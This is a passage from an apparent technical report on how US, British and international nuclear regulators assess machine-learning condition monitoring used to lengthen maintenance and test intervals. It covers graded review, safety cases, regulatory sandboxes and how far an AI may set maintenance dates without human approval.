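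According to the NRC's meeting summary, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), an NRC official said in May 2026 that the agency may look at cybersecurity when it considers condition monitoring. Cybersecurity matters more when several units are monitored centrally, because a single altered model could affect all of them. At the same meeting, the reactor developer TerraPower said it hoped eventually to monitor nine units from one location.

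### How closely the NRC would look

Iyengar described a four-factor approach to deciding how closely to examine a monitoring system. It comes from a February 2026 NRC report, which calls it a risk-informed graded approach. Iyengar gave no formula for combining the factors, so the grades in this table are illustrative.

| Factor | Alarm on a ventilation fan's bearing | Model that extends an emergency pump's test interval from three months to 18 |
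|---|---|---|
| Safety significance | Low (RISC-3) | High (RISC-1) |
| Function | Descriptive: reports that vibration is above a limit | Predictive: estimates whether the pump will stay healthy until the next test |
| Consequence of failure | Staff find the worn bearing at the next routine inspection | A fault stays hidden up to six times as long, perhaps in both trains |
| Maturity | Proven over decades | New for standby pumps |
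| Likely scrutiny | Light | Heavy |

For the fan, an inspector might ask why engineers chose that vibration limit and whether anyone tests the sensor. For the pump, the NRC would probably want evidence of coverage for each failure mode, independent verification, control over retraining and a backstop interval.

The consequence of failure is the factor a licensee can most easily change. If engineers used the pump model only to schedule maintenance earlier, a missed fault would stay hidden no longer than it does today, although the equipment would still be in RISC-1 and the technology would still be new. By contrast, if the plant stopped routine inspections of the fan because it had an alarm, the alarm's failure to sound would matter more. If the fan cooled a diesel generator's room, its failure could disable the diesel, so the fan might not belong in RISC-3.

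A plausible but wrong report that the pump is healthy is more dangerous than a malfunction that blanks the screen, because it looks exactly like a correct report. A blank screen is fairly harmless, since staff notice it and can go back to the fixed schedule.

Grading by equipment class can also underestimate some risks. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe an AI system that analyzes maintenance data for a turbine, which is not safety equipment, and decides which tasks the plant can cut. Less maintenance could cause more turbine trips, each of which can shut down the reactor and require its safety systems to act.

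Participants at the May meeting asked how far the NRC oversees monitoring of equipment that is not safety-related. According to the NRC summary, the agency was preparing for applications that use monitoring to meet regulatory requirements, especially for inservice testing. The turbine example would not necessarily involve such an application.

### The Argonne and Sandia mock review

The NRC had two national laboratories rehearse a review to find out what one would involve. Argonne prepared a mock submission for PRO-AID, its physics-based diagnostic program, and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. Vilim and colleagues presented the results in September 2025.

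The submission concerned a sodium purification system at an Argonne test facility for advanced reactors. Such reactors use liquid sodium as a coolant, and impurities in it can block narrow passages. The system's cold trap cools some of the sodium so that impurities come out of solution. Vilim and colleagues treated the system as safety-significant.

Sandia split the evaluation into two steps. Reviewers first decided whether the safety analysis was complete enough to review, using five criteria from the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, each with four levels.

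| Criterion | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence, tested with end users, strong analysis of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have an accurate mental model of the system |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence in the system's integrity |
| Usability | None | Intuitive and adapts to the user and task |

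In the second step, reviewers used the same five headings to examine the safety of the whole system, including the people who use it. Vilim and colleagues warn that the best-performing model may not produce the safest system. A slightly less accurate model could be safer if engineers understand its alarms and can tell when it is wrong.

Sandia's reviewers then sent Argonne requests for additional information, as the NRC does in a real review. Vilim and colleagues list 12 example questions: three about how the developers built and tested the system, two about its behavior, and seven about using it in a plant.

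One of the seven is how to set the prior probabilities, the assumed chances of each fault before the software sees any readings. These can decide the diagnosis. Suppose the readings are 20 times as likely with a blocked cold trap as with a failed thermometer. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 for a blockage and 1 in 100 for a failed thermometer, the odds are two to one in favor of a blockage. If thermometers at this plant fail more often, and their prior is 1 in 20, the odds become five to two in favor of a failed thermometer. The plant would then replace the thermometer while the trap might be blocked. A developer can't choose these numbers well without the plant's own failure records.

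The reviewers also asked how to set the detection threshold and how to check the program's uncertainty estimates. If software reports 90 percent confidence in each of many diagnoses, about nine in ten should prove correct. A plant with only two recorded faults can't check this. The reviewers also asked when to recalibrate the model, what logic the software uses to declare a sensor faulty, and how its output fits into the plant's maintenance procedures. The last question is easy to overlook in a laboratory, but if no procedure covers a 70 percent chance of a blockage, plant staff may do nothing.

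Vilim and colleagues concluded that the NRC could use the readiness criteria as a checklist, so that applicants know in advance what reviewers will look for. They also concluded that developers should think about deployment during the research, and that reviewers should pay close attention to deployment. The exercise is more useful as a list of questions than as evidence that such a system would pass. PRO-AID is easier to review than most learned models because engineers can check its physical equations.

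The team expected to publish a full report in early 2026. The NRC's overview of its AI work, which the agency reviewed in November, did not include the report, nor was it among the five condition-monitoring reports Iyengar listed in May.

Argonne has since used PRO-AID and the sodium system to test AI agents that exchange information between applicants and reviewers, either informally or as formal requests. Dave (2026) proposes these agents in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*. Dave's team analyzed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews, found no blocking issue in 95 percent of the interactions, and estimates that the agents could shorten reviews by 65 percent. The agents could help with a question about how developers divided their data, because the answer is on file, but not with a question about coverage if the plant has too few faults to measure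 it.

### Gaps in the NRC's guidance

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit in Texas, did the assessment, and the NRC published it in October 2024. The institute examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. For each guide, the institute asked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether it gave reviewers enough guidance to evaluate the result.

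The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the largest category was periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the guides imply that people do the work. The regulations are less of an obstacle than the guides, because most require an action without specifying that a human must perform it. They also generally don't prescribe a method of calculation, except that models of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness must be based on physics.

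The guides on safety-related software were adequate, but the institute thought they might need additions for AI. Reviewers would need to know whether the training data were sufficient and covered the full range of conditions. The institute also called for fail-safe designs that detect unfamiliar inputs and abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. It found no widely accepted AI standards that could fill the gaps.

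An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond, which Dennis (2025) lists in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred five forms of guidance, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a regulatory guide covering all uses of AI. It was least keen on writing new regulations, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards or changing nothing. It recommended starting with subjects where AI will soon affect regulated work, such as online monitoring.

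The NRC now describes its framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas where clarification may help. Dennis observed that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. A plant can therefore apply to use a machine-learning model today, but it would have to guess how much evidence is enough. Dennis suggests early meetings and draft reports, and points to earlier NRC evaluations of machine learning as a guide.

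The first practical test may come from a new plant. According to the NRC meeting summary, TerraPower intends to use continuous condition monitoring to meet ASME's new OM-2 testing standard at its Natrium plant in Wyoming, which it wants online in 2030. The plant's main safety-related components are air-operated valves, and maintenance engineers would use the monitoring data to schedule work. The summary does not say whether TerraPower would use machine learning, but either way the NRC would have to decide what evidence can replace a periodic test.

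### Can anyone calculate the chance that a model fails?

The most serious objection to relying on a learned model comes from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, who state in their 2024 paper that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A probabilistic risk assessment needs a probability for everything it takes credit for, so the lack of such a method seems to rule out giving a plant credit for monitoring by a learned model.

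The regulators also argue that testing alone can't give significant assurance, because a complex system has too many internal states to test them all. This is a strong argument against exhaustive testing, but statistical testing doesn't require covering every state. It estimates how often the model fails by running it on a random sample of the cases it will meet in service, without examining its internal states.

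How useful that is depends on how low the failure probability must be. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reactor protection function fails less than once in 10,000 demands, testers would need about 30,000 successes in a row. A model that supports 18-month pump tests can be allowed to miss up to 17 percent of faults, so 17 successes in a row would be enough for the same confidence. The regulators' statement is therefore too broad for maintenance software, which can tolerate a much higher failure rate.

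In practice, though, statistical testing can show little about a system that monitors a standby pump, because the sample has to represent future faults and these pumps have very few faults to sample. The result also applies only to the version tested, in conditions like those of the test. Godbole and colleagues quantified the uncertainty of their leak estimates by varying the inputs. This shows how measurement errors affect the estimates, but it can't reveal a kind of fault that the measurements don't capture, like the heat exchanger leak that the NRC's recirculation pump detector missed.

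CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC instead suggest limiting what the AI can do. If every output that the surrounding system allows is safe, the AI's own failure probability matters much less. For a maintenance model, the limit is the backstop interval. If the model can extend the illustrative pump's test interval from three months to at most six, unavailability rises by no more than about a third, even if the model detects no faults. This assumes that longer idle periods don't cause new faults. With an 18-month limit, unavailability could more than triple.

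This is the most practical answer, but if the worst case at six months is acceptable, the plant could probably justify six months without a model. The plant needs the model only when it wants an interval that would be unacceptable without one, and then the model's failure probability matters again. A sensible compromise is to raise the limit in steps, as plants do for check valves, while collecting evidence of what the model detects. The plant should also limit how much extra work the model can trigger, since unnecessary overhauls have their own risks.

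The regulators also suggest an independent system reliable enough to manage the consequences if the AI fails. For a pump, that could be a fixed vibration limit, an oil analysis or a conventional test. Suppose a model and a simple check each catch 60 percent of developing faults. Together they catch 84 percent if their misses are independent, just enough for 18-month tests, but only 60 percent if they miss the same faults. A vibration limit that uses the same sensor as the model would be a poor choice, because a loose sensor could disable both. Oil analysis would be better, since metal particles can reveal wear even when the vibration data are wrong.

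In newer work, researchers have mostly stopped looking for a single failure probability. The graded approach helps reviewers decide how much evidence to ask for. Iyengar reports that NRC researchers are also developing a framework for evaluating machine learning used to monitor passive components, which have no moving parts. The framework covers autonomy, reliability and explainability.

Vilim and colleagues propose deriving the required accuracy from the AI's effect on the safety of the whole system. In the earlier diesel example, for instance, with quarterly tests and the failure rate tripled, the increase in core damage frequency stays within the NRC's limit of 1 in a million per year if monitoring catches at least 41 percent of all hidden faults. Detecting four out of four real faults would be enough to demonstrate that rate.

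But the 41 percent has to include faults that disable both diesels. If the model catches every other fault but none of those, the increase is still about 1.5 in a million. A developer could therefore improve the model's average accuracy and still not meet the limit, while a monthly check of the fuel that both diesels share might do more for safety.

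## British safety cases and the international regulatory trials

In Britain, the licensee has to explain why a longer interval is safe enough, and ONR judges the explanation. Britain has no equivalent of the NRC's limit of 1 in a million per year on the risk added by changing one interval.

### How a goal-setting system works

British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the licensee. The main goal is to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under long-standing case law, a licensee must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

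Suppose a British plant wants to test its two diesel generators quarterly instead of monthly. At £3,000 a test, avoiding 16 tests a year would save £48,000. In the earlier diesel example, this change raised the core damage frequency by 0.71 in a million per year. If analysts value the harm from such an accident at £10 billion, the added risk amounts to about £7,100 a year, and the extra tests cost nearly seven times as much as the harm they prevent. If they value it at £100 billion, the added risk amounts to £71,000 a year, which is more than the saving. No fixed ratio defines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the licensee has to defend both its figures and its conclusion. If monitoring could remove half of the added risk cheaply, the licensee would also have to install it or explain why not.

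The licensee sets out this reasoning in a safety case, which its license requires. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the guidance that inspectors use, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a plant is safe at each stage of its life. Licensees can choose their own risk criteria and depart from ONR's principles if they achieve equivalent safety.

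ONR uses numerical levels to judge a plant's total risk. It considers an accident risk above 1 in 10,000 per year unacceptable for any individual. Below 1 in a million per year, inspectors don't seek further improvements. These levels have no legal force, and the licensee still has to show that any risk between them is ALARP.

In the draft, ONR expects the safety case to identify how often staff test, inspect and maintain equipment, in line with guidance from the designer or manufacturer. A licensee that relied on a model to exceed the manufacturer's interval would therefore need to justify the difference. According to ONR's *safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), comments closed on September 18, and ONR aimed to publish the final version in December.

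### Licence Condition 28

British nuclear site licenses share a standard set of conditions. Licence Condition 28, quoted in ONR's *LC 28*, a guide for inspectors updated in March 2026, requires "regular and systematic" examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of all plant that may affect safety. The licensee must prepare a plant maintenance schedule and have qualified people do each job within the interval the schedule specifies, and missing an interval breaches the license.

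The intervals come from the safety case, not from the condition. ONR's *Examination, Inspection, Maintenance and Testing of items important to Safety* (2023) tells inspectors to look for a clear trail from the safety case through the schedule to the maintenance instructions.

A change needs ONR's approval only if it affects a part of the schedule that ONR has approved. At reactor sites, ONR approves a high-level section called the preface. For operating power reactors, the preface sets how long the reactor may run between maintenance shutdowns. The licensee can change the rest of the schedule through its own process for controlling modifications, which Licence Condition 22 requires. Licence Condition 30 lets ONR agree to a longer operating period.

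| Change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A new test interval for a pump in the main schedule | The licensee, with a justification that matches the pump's importance to safety |
| A permanent change to the time between shutdowns in the preface | ONR has to approve it |
| A single job postponed beyond its interval | The licensee if ONR has not approved the schedule; otherwise ONR may have to agree |
| A reactor kept running past its shutdown date | ONR may agree to an extension |

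A British licensee therefore has more control over the interval of a routine pump test than most US licensees do. It has less control over work that needs a shutdown, because the preface limits how long the reactor can run before staff get access.

ONR also withdrew its approval of the prefaces at nine former power station sites, including Sizewell A and Wylfa (ONR, 2025). It called the approvals "unnecessarily bureaucratic" because inspections and other oversight already provided the same safety benefit. The decision did not cover operating reactors.

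Condition monitoring can help licensees decide when maintenance is needed, but ONR expects the safety case to justify relying on it. For each technique, ONR wants to know what the licensee measures, which results are acceptable and whether the monitoring addresses all potential failure modes. The NRC's recirculation pump detector would probably fall short on the last point, since it missed the heat exchanger leak.

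Because the schedule has to specify an interval, a licensee could not replace the interval with "when the model raises an alarm". The licensee could specify a maximum interval and let engineers use the model to choose dates within it. Sizewell B's transmitter program works this way, with a maximum of eight years.

### A safety case for yearly pump tests

Many safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that has to be true for the plant to be safe, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For ONR's first AI trial, the consultancy Adelard divided the case for an AI system into three main claims: its requirements are well enough defined, it meets them now, and it will meet them in the future.

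The same structure applies to the illustrative pump. Suppose its safety case claims an unavailability of no more than 0.003, and the licensee wants to test it yearly instead of quarterly. Without monitoring, yearly tests would give 0.0046. The model would have to detect at least 37 percent of developing faults to reduce that to 0.003.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right: 37 percent coverage is enough | The unavailability formula gives 0.003 at this coverage | The pump's failure rate, the test time and the reliability claimed in the safety case |
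| The model meets the requirement now | It has caught enough real faults of each important kind | Fault records, seeded-fault tests and wear measurements from overhauls |
| The model will keep meeting it | Staff control every change and return to quarterly tests if the model is unreliable | Version records, sensor checks, repeat tests and a backstop interval |

The requirement is much lower than the 75 percent needed to keep hidden faults from increasing. With quarterly tests, the pump's unavailability is 0.0020, which is lower than the claim in the safety case, and the licensee would be giving up that margin. ALARP still applies to the margin, so besides meeting the claim, the licensee would have to show that keeping the lower figure would cost too much for the risk it avoids.

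The second claim is the weakest. If the faults were a random sample, catching three in a row would demonstrate at least 37 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence. But a station with four such pumps would average one failure in about 29 years, so collecting three could take most of a century. Sizewell B is Britain's only operating pressurized water reactor, so its licensee would probably need records from similar pumps abroad and would have to show that they were comparable.

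A narrower claim would be easier to support. Suppose bearing wear and low oil cause 40 percent of the pump's failures, and seeded-fault tests show that the model detects 95 percent of them. That gives 38 percent coverage, which is just enough, and the licensee would not have to claim that the model detects anything else. The licensee would need 59 successful tests on separate faults to demonstrate the 95 percent detection rate, and good failure records to support the 40 percent share. If the true share were 35 percent, coverage would drop to 33 percent and the case would fail.

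The case would also need separate evidence about faults that disable both trains.

### The 2023 sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England, describe the nuclear industry's first sandbox in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*. The project took eight months and covered two applications. One used AI "to ensure appropriate and targeted plant maintenance", and the other was a robot that handled radioactive material in a sealed glovebox.

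The participants first defined the maintenance task as using plant data to support claims about structural integrity, meaning that vessels, pipes and other structures will not break. They worried that this was too broad and narrowed the task to helping inspectors find defects before a component fails. Inspectors, supported by modeling, already had about a 90 percent chance of detecting a defect. The AI could either recommend items to inspect or act as a supervisor, in which case nobody would inspect the items it ruled out.

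The supervisory role resembles a longer maintenance interval, since people stop checking items that the software does not flag. If the AI selected items containing 90 percent of the defects, and inspectors found 90 percent of those, overall detection would fall to 81 percent. ONR and the Environment Agency suggested that skipping some inspections might still be ALARP if it spared inspectors an unnecessary radiation dose or freed them for other inspections. The licensee would have to show that this benefit outweighed the extra missed defects.

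Participants recommended introducing AI in phases, first as an adviser on systems with no safety significance. The appropriate level of caution would depend on how much authority the AI had, what its failure could cause, how complex the application was and whether the AI kept learning in service. Participants described several levels of authority, from giving a panel of experts one more piece of evidence to making continuous decisions that nobody reviewed. They thought human experts should make highly significant decisions at first, perhaps with one panel member representing the AI's output.

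Phasing is limited by another of their findings, that when an AI system moves to a new use, its owner should assume the existing training data are no longer adequate. Using a model successfully on ventilation fans would therefore give staff experience with alarms and procedures, but little evidence that the model could detect faults in an emergency pump. A trial on the pump itself would be more useful, with the model only giving advice while staff continued the quarterly tests. Those tests would also show which faults the model had missed.

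A separate workshop on plant data considered how far a safety case could rely on machine learning. Participants thought machine learning could inform automated processes for equipment of low safety significance, and could help reduce excessive margins for more important equipment if engineers treated the uncertainty cautiously. ONR thought machine learning would be difficult to use as a primary argument for the most important components, although it might provide useful insights. ONR was more open to probabilistic methods based on AI and plant data for less critical components whose main degradation mechanisms are known.

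Like the Canadian, British and US regulators in 2024, the participants concluded that nobody could yet make a numerical reliability claim for an AI component. They added that trying to do so could encourage the wrong behavior. They recommended assuming that the AI component will fail where a failure could have significant consequences. For the illustrative pump, that means giving the model no credit. The longest test interval that keeps unavailability at 0.003 is then just over seven months, so yearly tests would not be justified.

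A licensee could reasonably object that the pump case needs only 37 percent coverage, but would have to persuade ONR to accept a kind of evidence that the participants doubted.

They also identified a gap in good practice for maintaining and testing the AI systems themselves. They recommended locking the algorithms and controlling every modification, because a system that kept learning could conflict with ONR's guidance on modifications and operating instructions. Staff should start with a "spirit of distrust" toward the AI, but might eventually have to justify overruling it.

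These findings are the judgments of regulators, licensees and other specialists, who worked best in groups of about 15. They discussed a mock safety case but had no results from a maintenance model. ONR and the Environment Agency did not adopt the findings as formal regulatory positions.

### The 2026 sandbox

ONR led a second project from September 2025 to March 2026, with more detailed examples from licensees. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two cases, both using computer vision, the automated analysis of images. In both, developers would train the model on labeled examples and then freeze it, so it would not learn in service.

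The first case concerned X-ray images of welds for Rolls-Royce Submarines and the Hinkley Point C power station. The AI would sort the images into cleared and defective. A radiographer would review those with defects that needed action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target was the current industry standard, a 90 percent probability of detecting such defects with 95 percent confidence.

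Detecting 29 defects in a row would meet that target. Defective welds are scarce too, and ONR suggested considering synthetic data or data from other applications. But a company can make test welds with known defects and photograph them in an afternoon, while realistic wear in a pump may take years to develop.

The weld case also shows the limits of checking a sample. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 images show an unacceptable defect and the AI detects 90 percent of those. It then clears ten images that show defects. A radiographer who rechecks 5 percent of the cleared images has only a 40 percent chance of finding any of those ten. Occasional tests of pumps that a model had judged healthy could miss faulty pumps in the same way.

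The second case concerned radioactive waste at Sellafield and at sites run by Nuclear Restoration Services. One system would use video of falling drops to estimate how runny waste sludge was, and a qualified person would then decide how full to make the container. Another would identify particular items of waste. It detected about 80 percent of them, and a conventional gamma-ray detector would check the radioactivity of those it found.

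ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether a real system could meet the requirements would depend on its detailed design and use. ONR states that the findings rest on limited information and are not a formal regulatory position, and that an independent team would assess any actual application.

The result is encouraging for AI in general but provides little evidence about maintenance intervals. In some of the examples, other steps in the work would limit the harm if the AI failed, so safety depended less on the AI. For a standby pump, the periodic test is the step that limits the harm, and a longer interval makes that test less frequent.

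Licensees remain legally accountable for a vendor's model, but the vendor may cite intellectual property when asked for evidence of how it works. ONR advises licensees to settle this with the vendor early. It also wants a way to decide which changes to a model require repeating the full validation and which need less. Licensees should compare AI with other options over the whole life of the system, including its effect on staff skills. If a model does most of the diagnosis for ten years, the plant may have few engineers left who can recognize when it is wrong.

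Summarizing newer research in the same report, ONR writes that researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But it also sees signs that good system design, such as combining AI with conventional technology, may make an adequate safety case possible for some applications.

### RegLab's first full cycle

The British pilot led to RegLab, an international project that the NEA coordinates. *International Regulatory Sandbox* (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025) gives its dates as March 2025 to September 2027. A smaller international pilot in 2024 had already covered autonomous maintenance.

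About 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists met in Toronto on October 23 and 24, 2025. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes their hypothetical case, in which AI would monitor live data from many sensors for abnormal behavior. The plant would use the results to detect faults early, manage changing risk, set a risk-informed maintenance schedule and justify operating closer to its limits.

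Extending maintenance intervals and operating closer to equipment limits can compete for the same margin. Suppose a pump can lose 6 percent of its head before it becomes unfit, and it loses half a percent a month. It reaches the limit in 12 months. If the plant uses monitoring to justify an operating change that needs half of that margin, the pump reaches the limit in six months. A safety case has to consider the two changes together because the margin can't support both a yearly interval and the operating change.

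The project released its report on this cycle in 2026. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants saw potential for better safety margins, earlier detection and lower costs. They concluded that uses with high safety implications need several independent layers of protection as well as explainability, the ability to show how an AI system reached its result.

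In the NRC's pump experiment, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the detector's output could not have revealed the heat exchanger leak, because it would have covered only the measurements the detector used. Explanations are most useful after an alarm, when engineers can check them against the machine. If a model misses a fault, engineers may have no reason to look for one.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports some additional protections that participants suggested. Fixed rules or a physical model could check the AI's output, or the AI could supplement a conventional analysis. Tight limits could keep the AI from operating outside the conditions in its training data.

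Participants also considered data assurance critical. NEA explains that the data must be representative, high-quality and well managed, and that a large quantity alone is not enough. Participants suggested independent checks and records that let an auditor trace each value to its source. For a standby pump, this would include showing which readings came from test runs, the operating conditions and what mechanics later found inside the pump.

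According to Nuclear News, legal responsibility or regulatory expectations might shift if regulators could see a plant's live data. For example, a licensee might argue that ONR had seen the same warning and done nothing, although British law keeps the main responsibility with the licensee.

The group recommended developing guidance on validation, uncertainty, the practical limits of AI and the management of remaining risks. RegLab therefore listed what a standard of evidence should cover, but did not set the standard itself. A second cycle examined maintenance in more depth. About 40 participants met in Jeju, Korea, in May 2026 to consider AI agents that plan maintenance with and without human supervision. A public report on the findings will follow, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026).

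### Who decides what evidence is enough

In both Britain and the United States, the licensee has to show that a longer interval is safe, but the main difference is who defines adequate evidence. A US licensee with a Surveillance Frequency Control Program follows NEI's approved method, which specifies the risk limits, the sensitivity calculation and the number of successful tests required before another extension. A British licensee has to propose its own reliability target, level of confidence and test program, and justify them to ONR.

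ONR argues that goal-setting regulation can accommodate AI better than rule-based regulation, where standards and guidance often need time to mature. ONR was assessing its own system, and neither of its 2026 cases had gone through a real safety assessment. Transmitter monitoring gives the argument some support, since Sizewell B adopted it many years before US plants did. But once the NRC had accepted AMS's report, any US plant with suitable transmitters could build on it instead of making the whole case again.

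British and US licensees would both have to propose their own standard of evidence for a learned model. In the US, the NRC would have to accept that standard before the change if NEI's method did not cover it. A British licensee could make a similar change to its main maintenance schedule without ONR's prior approval, but would have to defend the evidence if an inspector challenged it.

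## Could an AI set maintenance frequencies without human approval?

A British licensee can change most of its maintenance schedule without asking ONR first, and a US licensee can postpone most overhauls without asking the NRC. In both cases, someone at the plant still makes the decision. If a model became good enough at spotting early signs of failure, a licensee might want to leave that decision to the model. Current rules prevent this for some intervals and don't address it for others.

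### Four ways to share the decision

An AI could have any of four roles:

- It advises. Engineers weigh its assessment against test results, oil samples and their own experience, then choose the date themselves.
- It proposes a date, which takes effect only when a person approves it.
- It sets dates itself, within limits that people approved beforehand.
- It sets dates without limits.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 has a scale of autonomy for AI in nuclear plants. The right-hand column applies the scale to maintenance.

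| NRC level | Who decides | Maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | Staff | A fixed calendar |
| 1: Insight | A person, assisted by a machine | Advice on equipment that can't affect plant safety |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out the machine's recommendations | Advice or proposals on an emergency pump |
| 3: Operation | A machine, supervised by a person | The AI sets the pump's test dates while staff watch and can step in |
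| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine | The AI sets the dates and nobody checks them |

The NRC calls these levels "notional", and its plan is not legally binding. It expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

The scale measures how much people supervise the AI, but not how much the AI is allowed to change. An unsupervised AI that could move a test by one week would be at level 4, while a supervised AI that could postpone the same test for ten years would be at level 3, although the supervised one could do far more harm. A plant therefore has to specify both the supervision and the limits on what the AI can change.

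The NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation, in which a system follows rules that people wrote in advance. One such rule would be to overhaul a pump at the next outage if its vibration exceeds 7 millimeters per second. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both when to act and what to do. Many maintenance systems would fall between the two, because a trained model would detect the fault and a fixed rule would set the date.

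Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, rates risk on two scales, autonomy and consequence. The autonomy scale rates informative and advisory systems as low risk, systems with limited control as medium and fully autonomous systems as high. The consequence scale rates a failure as high risk if it significantly affects a safety function and is hard to detect. A model that only advises, but wrongly reports that an emergency pump is healthy, would be low risk on the autonomy scale and high risk on the consequence scale. Adelard designed the scales for control and instrumentation systems, but the consequence scale is also the better guide for maintenance. Adelard warns that an advisory system can be high risk if it misleads operators about critical decisions.

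A maintenance model acts by changing dates in the plant's scheduling software. Human approval is more valuable when the model postpones a job than when it brings one forward. To bring a job forward, planners have to find a slot, operators have to release the equipment and mechanics have to open it, and any of them can ask why the date changed. Nobody has to do anything when a job is postponed, so a mistake can easily go unnoticed.

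### What current rules allow

Most of the rules limit the interval but don't specify who or what may choose a date within it. The table shows how the US and British requirements apply to the four roles. It combines advice and proposals because a person makes the decision in both.

| Interval | AI advises or proposes | AI sets dates within approved limits | AI sets dates without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
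| US overhauls | Allowed | Not addressed, so the licensee could probably permit it | Not expressly forbidden, but hard to defend to inspectors |
| US inservice tests | Allowed | Only if the code or an NRC-authorized alternative permits variable dates | Not allowed |
| US replacement dates | Allowed | Only within the part's qualified life | Not allowed |
| US surveillance tests | Allowed | Probably needs a license amendment | Not allowed |
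| British main maintenance schedule | Allowed | Possible within the schedule's maximum interval | Not allowed |
| British time between maintenance shutdowns | Allowed | Only within the period ONR has approved | Not allowed |

An AI would have the most freedom to set frequencies for US overhauls. The Maintenance Rule requires the licensee to show that maintenance is effective, but not to show that a person chose each date. It also requires the licensee to assess and manage the added risk before doing maintenance, so an AI that ordered an overhaul could not take the pump out of service without that assessment.

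Two of the requirements explicitly call for human judgment. NEI's method requires a panel of plant staff to approve each new surveillance interval, and Sizewell B's regulator required human analysts to take part in decisions about transmitter calibration. Replacing the people in either case would require changing the license or the approval.

Other documents, such as the NRC's guides on periodic testing, only assume that a person does the work. A licensee can propose a different approach and justify it. A summary published by the NRC suggests drawing on the experience of US medicines and aviation regulators, and mentions a possible pilot program to help evaluate AI-enabled calculations in licensed work.

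Licence Condition 28 requires qualified people to carry out the maintenance, but it doesn't specify who must pick a date within an interval. If an AI kept changing the maximum interval, the licensee would have to treat each change as a modification.

British policy is moving toward more autonomy for AI. ONR says one aim of its 2026 sandbox is to move gradually from AI uses with low autonomy and low safety significance to beneficial uses with more of both. In March 2026, the British government accepted all 47 recommendations of a review of nuclear regulation, including a program to increase the use of digital technologies such as AI. The review mentions predictive maintenance as a possible benefit, but accepting its recommendations did not change Licence Condition 28.

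Canada's nuclear regulator identified this problem earlier. According to a summary of *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, companies wanted to replace parts only when an AI judged it necessary. The summary says this promised very large savings, but calls it a regulatory risk because regulators knew too little about AI. This approach would have no backstop, so it corresponds to the fourth role.

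### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including safety components used in supplying electricity. It is unclear whether this covers a maintenance model for an emergency pump. It might, because a missed fault could leave the reactor less protected. But the model does not directly protect anything, and the pump cools the reactor instead of supplying electricity.

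Even if the duty applies, it does not require a person to approve every date. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. An AI that set dates within approved limits could meet those requirements.

The Act as adopted applied this duty from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it for this group of systems, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The Act does not bind plants in Britain or the United States, although a vendor that also sells to plants in France or Finland might design its software to comply.

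Bye (2026) asks in *AI and Operational Boundaries* whether there can be human oversight without human insight. An engineer may have full authority to reject a maintenance date chosen by a model but be unable to tell that the date is wrong.

### The 2024 RegLab pilot

Regulators have discussed an AI that plans maintenance by itself. In November 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators took part in a pilot of what later became RegLab, along with EPRI, the IAEA, the NEA, the company Ennuvo, AI suppliers and nuclear licensees. According to Sefta and Smeatham, the pilot focused on how to make sound decisions when using AI. It considered governance and the human role for an AI "defining plant maintenance autonomously" and for an AI that generated safety documents.

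A careful reviewer can find a mistake in a safety document by reading it, but if the AI wrongly postpones maintenance on a pump, there may be no evidence of the mistake until the pump fails or someone tests it.

EPRI published a separate report on the pilot. Sefta and Smeatham describe its subjects but not its conclusions. They stress that a sandbox does not bypass normal regulation or endorse a technology. The pilot therefore shows that regulators were willing to examine autonomous maintenance, but not that they would accept it. RegLab returned to the subject at its 2026 workshop in Jeju.

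### The case for removing approval

Speed is an argument for letting the AI bring work forward without human approval, but not for letting it postpone work. Suppose a worn bearing can be detected six weeks before it fails, and the plant's approval panel meets once a month. Waiting for the next meeting uses up about a third of that time on average, and more than two-thirds at worst. If approval of a postponement comes too late, the plant does one test it could have skipped, and the illustrative pump is out of service for two extra hours.

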